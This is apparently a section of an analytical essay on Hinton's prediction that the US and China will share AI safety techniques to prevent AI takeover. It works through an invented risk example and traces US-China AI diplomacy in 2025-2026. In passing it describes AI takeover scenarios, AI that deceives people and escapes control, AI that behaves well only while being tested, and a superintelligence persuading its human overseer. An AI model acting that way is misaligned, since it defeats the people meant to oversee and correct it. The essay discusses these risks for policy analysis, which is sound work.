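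Engineering training might still have made the leaders quicker to respond once the models improved. One way to test this would be to compare how engineers and non-engineers in the leadership understand AI, such as Chen Jining and Wang Huning, a political theorist on the Standing Committee. But the leaders do not publish their disagreements, and outsiders mostly have statements by Xi, who speaks for all of them.

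The remaining evidence is Hinton's impression of the official he met in Shanghai. In October 2026, Hinton noted that the US senators who attended a briefing on AI were the ones already concerned. The official was probably selected in the same way, so Hinton's caution about the senators applies equally to him.

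## Can the United States and China cooperate against AI takeover while they compete?

Hinton bases his prediction of cooperation on self-interest, so it does not depend on his good opinion of China's leaders. An AI that took over in one country would not stop at the border, so no government wants a takeover anywhere. A government that found a safety technique would therefore gain by giving it to its rivals. It would lose little by sharing it if, as Hinton believes, the methods for making AI benevolent are mostly separate from those for making it smarter, which the government could keep secret.

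### From "ought to" to "will"

Hinton made an early form of this argument in May 2023, just after announcing he was leaving Google. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he told a technology conference that everyone was "in the same boat" and so ought to be able to cooperate. Brown does not mention governments sharing safety techniques. Hinton also thought it naive to expect anyone to stop developing AI while companies and countries were competing.

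Hinton gave a fuller version of the argument in an interview that the podcast One Decision released on 24 July 2025, the day he met Chen Jining in Shanghai. In the transcript, *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war at the height of the Cold War. He said China, the United States and the smaller powers could cooperate in the same way to prevent AI takeover.

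One of the hosts, Richard Dearlove, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, saw this as a case for a worldwide disarmament treaty. Hinton disagreed. He said nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, while AI is useful in medicine, education and almost every industry, so nobody will stop developing it. A treaty on AI would also be much harder to monitor. Inspectors would need access to a country's servers, which no country would allow because the inspectors could then see everything.

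So Hinton wants governments to share safety methods rather than give something up. In Shanghai he proposed an international coalition of AI safety institutes that would develop ways to train AI to be benevolent, TMTPost reported. In October he told Jon Stewart that China would happily share such a method, because it doesn't want AI taking over in the United States either. He said countries "will collaborate" on this, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

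In 2023 Hinton had said only that the two countries ought to be able to cooperate. He explained why sharing safety techniques would be sensible, but governments often fail to do sensible things, and he gave Stewart no example of a government giving a safety technique to a rival.

Nuclear history offers a mixed precedent for such cooperation. In the 1960s American officials publicised the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them. When China asked for technical information about the locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapon design.

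### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states, A and B, are building superintelligence, and each faces a 10% chance that its AI takes over. A safety technique would cut a state's chance to 2%. A takeover in either state would be a disaster for both, and the two chances are independent.

If neither state has the technique, the chance that both escape a takeover is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, which leaves a 19% chance of a takeover in at least one of them. If only A has it, the chance that both escape is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882. If both have it, the chance is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.960.

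| Situation | A's own risk | B's own risk | Chance of a takeover somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the technique | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Only A has it | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Both have it | 2% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Both have it, but they race harder | 6.1% | 6.1% | 11.8% |

Sharing the technique with B cuts A's own risk by nearly 8 percentage points, so A benefits even if it cares nothing for B's people. Using the technique at home cut the joint risk by slightly less, from 19% to 11.8%.

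The last row of the table shows how a race could cancel the benefit of sharing. Suppose the technique also lets B build faster, and A speeds up to stay ahead. If both cut corners until each faces a 6.1% risk, the joint risk is back to 11.8%. If they race any harder, A is less safe than if it had kept the technique to itself.

A might also worry that sharing would make B more powerful. Suppose the technique makes B's AI more capable, so sharing it raises B's chance of dominating the world by 20 percentage points, while the risk of AI takeover still falls to 4.0%. Sharing is then worthwhile only if A thinks domination by B would be less than about 39% as bad as an AI takeover. Someone who expects a takeover to mean human extinction would probably share, but a government that thinks rule by its rival would be nearly as bad as a takeover would not.

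Hinton's claim about understanding bears on his claim about cooperation, because the more seriously leaders take AI takeover, compared with losing to their rival, the more capability they should be willing to risk leaking by cooperating.

### Can a government share safety without sharing capability?

AI researchers have often failed to keep safety and capability apart. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method for training AI on human preferences partly as safety work, and the same method later helped turn language models into products people wanted to use. An AI that reliably does what its makers intend is safer, but it is also more useful as a product or a weapon.

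Hinton hedged on this point in Shanghai. On the One Decision podcast, he said that the developers with the most resources should build very powerful benevolent AIs to keep malicious ones under control. A government with such an AI would have an enormous military advantage and would be very unlikely to give the system to its rival. It might share the training method, but only if the method revealed little about how to make the AI so powerful.

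In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). American officials who believe the accusation will scrutinize any safety research that reveals how the models work.

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues assessed how far cooperation in different areas of research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They concluded that rivals may be able to work together on shared protocols and on verification, meaning ways to check what an AI developer is doing. They are more hopeful about monitoring than Hinton was when Dearlove suggested a treaty, but the cooperation they describe is more modest than what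 he predicts, since neither protocols nor verification would make an AI benevolent.

American developers can already read some Chinese safety work for free. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released a framework for managing severe AI risks, along with a technical report that tested 18 leading models for warning signs such as deception and self-replication. Concordia AI, which worked on the framework, describes both in its newsletter *Special Edition* (2025). However, the laboratory shared methods for detecting danger, which it would probably share more readily than a method for removing it.

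### How would anyone know that the technique works?

Stewart's doubt about whether a seemingly harmless AI is harmless applies to any safety technique. A government would have even more reason to doubt a rival's technique, because the rival might have built in a hidden way to spy on the AI or control it.

Sharing a technique still has an advantage over a treaty, which requires each government to check what the other is doing. Hinton thinks neither would allow that. A government that receives a technique can try it on its own models without giving anyone access to its servers. It also doesn't have to trust the giver's intentions if its own scientists can read the method and repeat the results. Those scientists could probably find a crude trick, but they could not rule out that an AI had noticed the test and was behaving well only until the test ended.

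Even a doubtful technique could be worth sharing. Suppose, in the invented example, that A already uses the technique, and that a state which trusts a technique that doesn't work becomes careless, raising its risk from 10% to 20%. Sharing the technique with B would lower the joint risk as long as it was slightly more likely to work than to fail. With worse odds, A would mainly be spreading false confidence. Nobody knows how to estimate those odds for a system much smarter than its testers, and Hinton has not offered a way.

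### Racing with a shared technique

Hinton claims only that countries would be safer racing with a shared technique than without one, not that sharing would stop the race. In the invented example, his claim is true until the race has pushed each side's risk above 6.1%.

A race also makes the technique harder to find, because researchers have less time before the next, more capable system arrives. A state that has fallen behind may not use the technique if it makes AI slower or more expensive.

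Each state might also be tempted to leave the research to the other, since in the example the joint risk falls to 4.0% whichever state finds the technique. Hinton's proposed coalition of safety institutes could help, because its members would divide the work in advance.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. A columnist for the American site Townhall took nearly the opposite view in May 2026, calling mutual threat a foundation that holds "even when there is no trust".

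Much of McGuire's pessimism is compatible with Hinton's argument. A government that negotiates in bad faith would still want to stop its own AI from taking over, so it would have a selfish reason to use a technique that worked. Bad faith matters much more when governments agree to slow down or stay within limits, because each then has to rely on the other to keep its word.

### What have scientists and governments agreed?

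The fourth International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The signatories of its closing statement warned that advanced AI systems may deceive people and escape human control. Concordia AI reported that they called for safety assurances from AI developers, verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour, and more research on AI that is safe by design.

Hinton signed with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Other signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI; and a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun. Their signatures show that well-placed people in both countries can agree on the danger, but none of them could commit a government. The scientists met again in London in 2026 and signed another declaration, which also raised the possibility of losing control over AI, according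 to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at a conference the day after the Shanghai meeting ended, had less to do with takeover. According to Concordia AI, Chinese official media gave it three aims: cooperating on innovation, narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinating governance. Only the last leaves much room for preventing takeover. An action plan released at the same conference came closer to Hinton's idea. It called for shared platforms for safety testing and a system for exchanging information about threats, but did not name a government body to carry out these measures.

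A year later China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Few of them are likely to build superintelligence first. Even if an organisation of such countries succeeded, the United States and China would still have to solve most of Hinton's problem.

The two governments had already made some small commitments. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which called for international cooperation on AI risks. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, though the Townhall columnist says it produced nothing. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

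AI returned to the agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Trump told reporters that he and Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", but gave few specifics, according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026). After the meeting, China announced a dialogue on AI. The United States had made no similar announcement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

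Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too. At the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The summit still produced a regular dialogue and a channel for handling serious AI incidents, and both governments confirmed them (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Cold War analogy fits this channel best, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 to keep a crisis from becoming a war. But Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

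The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Officials could therefore hold many meetings without discussing superintelligence in Hinton's sense.

Within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Hinton's argument relies on interests that change slowly, but the American position changed several times in 2026.

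### The Shenzhen summit

In November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of everything the governments have discussed, this comes closest to the sharing that Hinton predicted, although tests can reveal a dangerous model without making it benevolent.

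Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, did not mention guardrails in its account of the meeting, which Xiong (2026) reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. The account has one sentence on AI safety, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Later in the account, Trump calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

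Such records are always selective, so the leaders may have agreed on more than Xinhua reported. But a guardrail that only one side describes, and without detail, is not yet much of a commitment. On the day they met, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules for AI.

The next day Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 nuclear agreement. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The rule could prevent accidents and some misuse, but it would do less against the danger Hinton describes, because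 he expects a superintelligence to be able to persuade the human in charge.

The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the summit, BigGo Finance reported. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Hinton expected the two countries to cooperate while competing. But neither government has announced that it will share a safety technique, and nobody has yet found one that would reliably work on a superintelligence, so the main part of his prediction remains untested. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

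### Did Europe and China lead?

Hinton expected Europe and China to lead, and did not expect the United States to lead while Trump was president. China has done part of what he expected. It proposed an international organisation and announced the dialogue first, and Xi raised human control of AI with Trump in September and November.

Europe has been less prominent than Hinton predicted, and it has no seat in the US-China dialogue. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, but that was two years before he spoke to Stewart. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes loss of control among the risks developers should assess. This supports his view that Europe is interested in regulation, but the code is a set of rules for companies, not a joint effort with China.

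The United States joined in much sooner than Hinton expected, despite Trump's reluctance. Berkowitz reported that Bessent made the incident channel a focus of his meetings with Chinese officials before the September summit. An American official therefore helped bring about the most concrete result so far.
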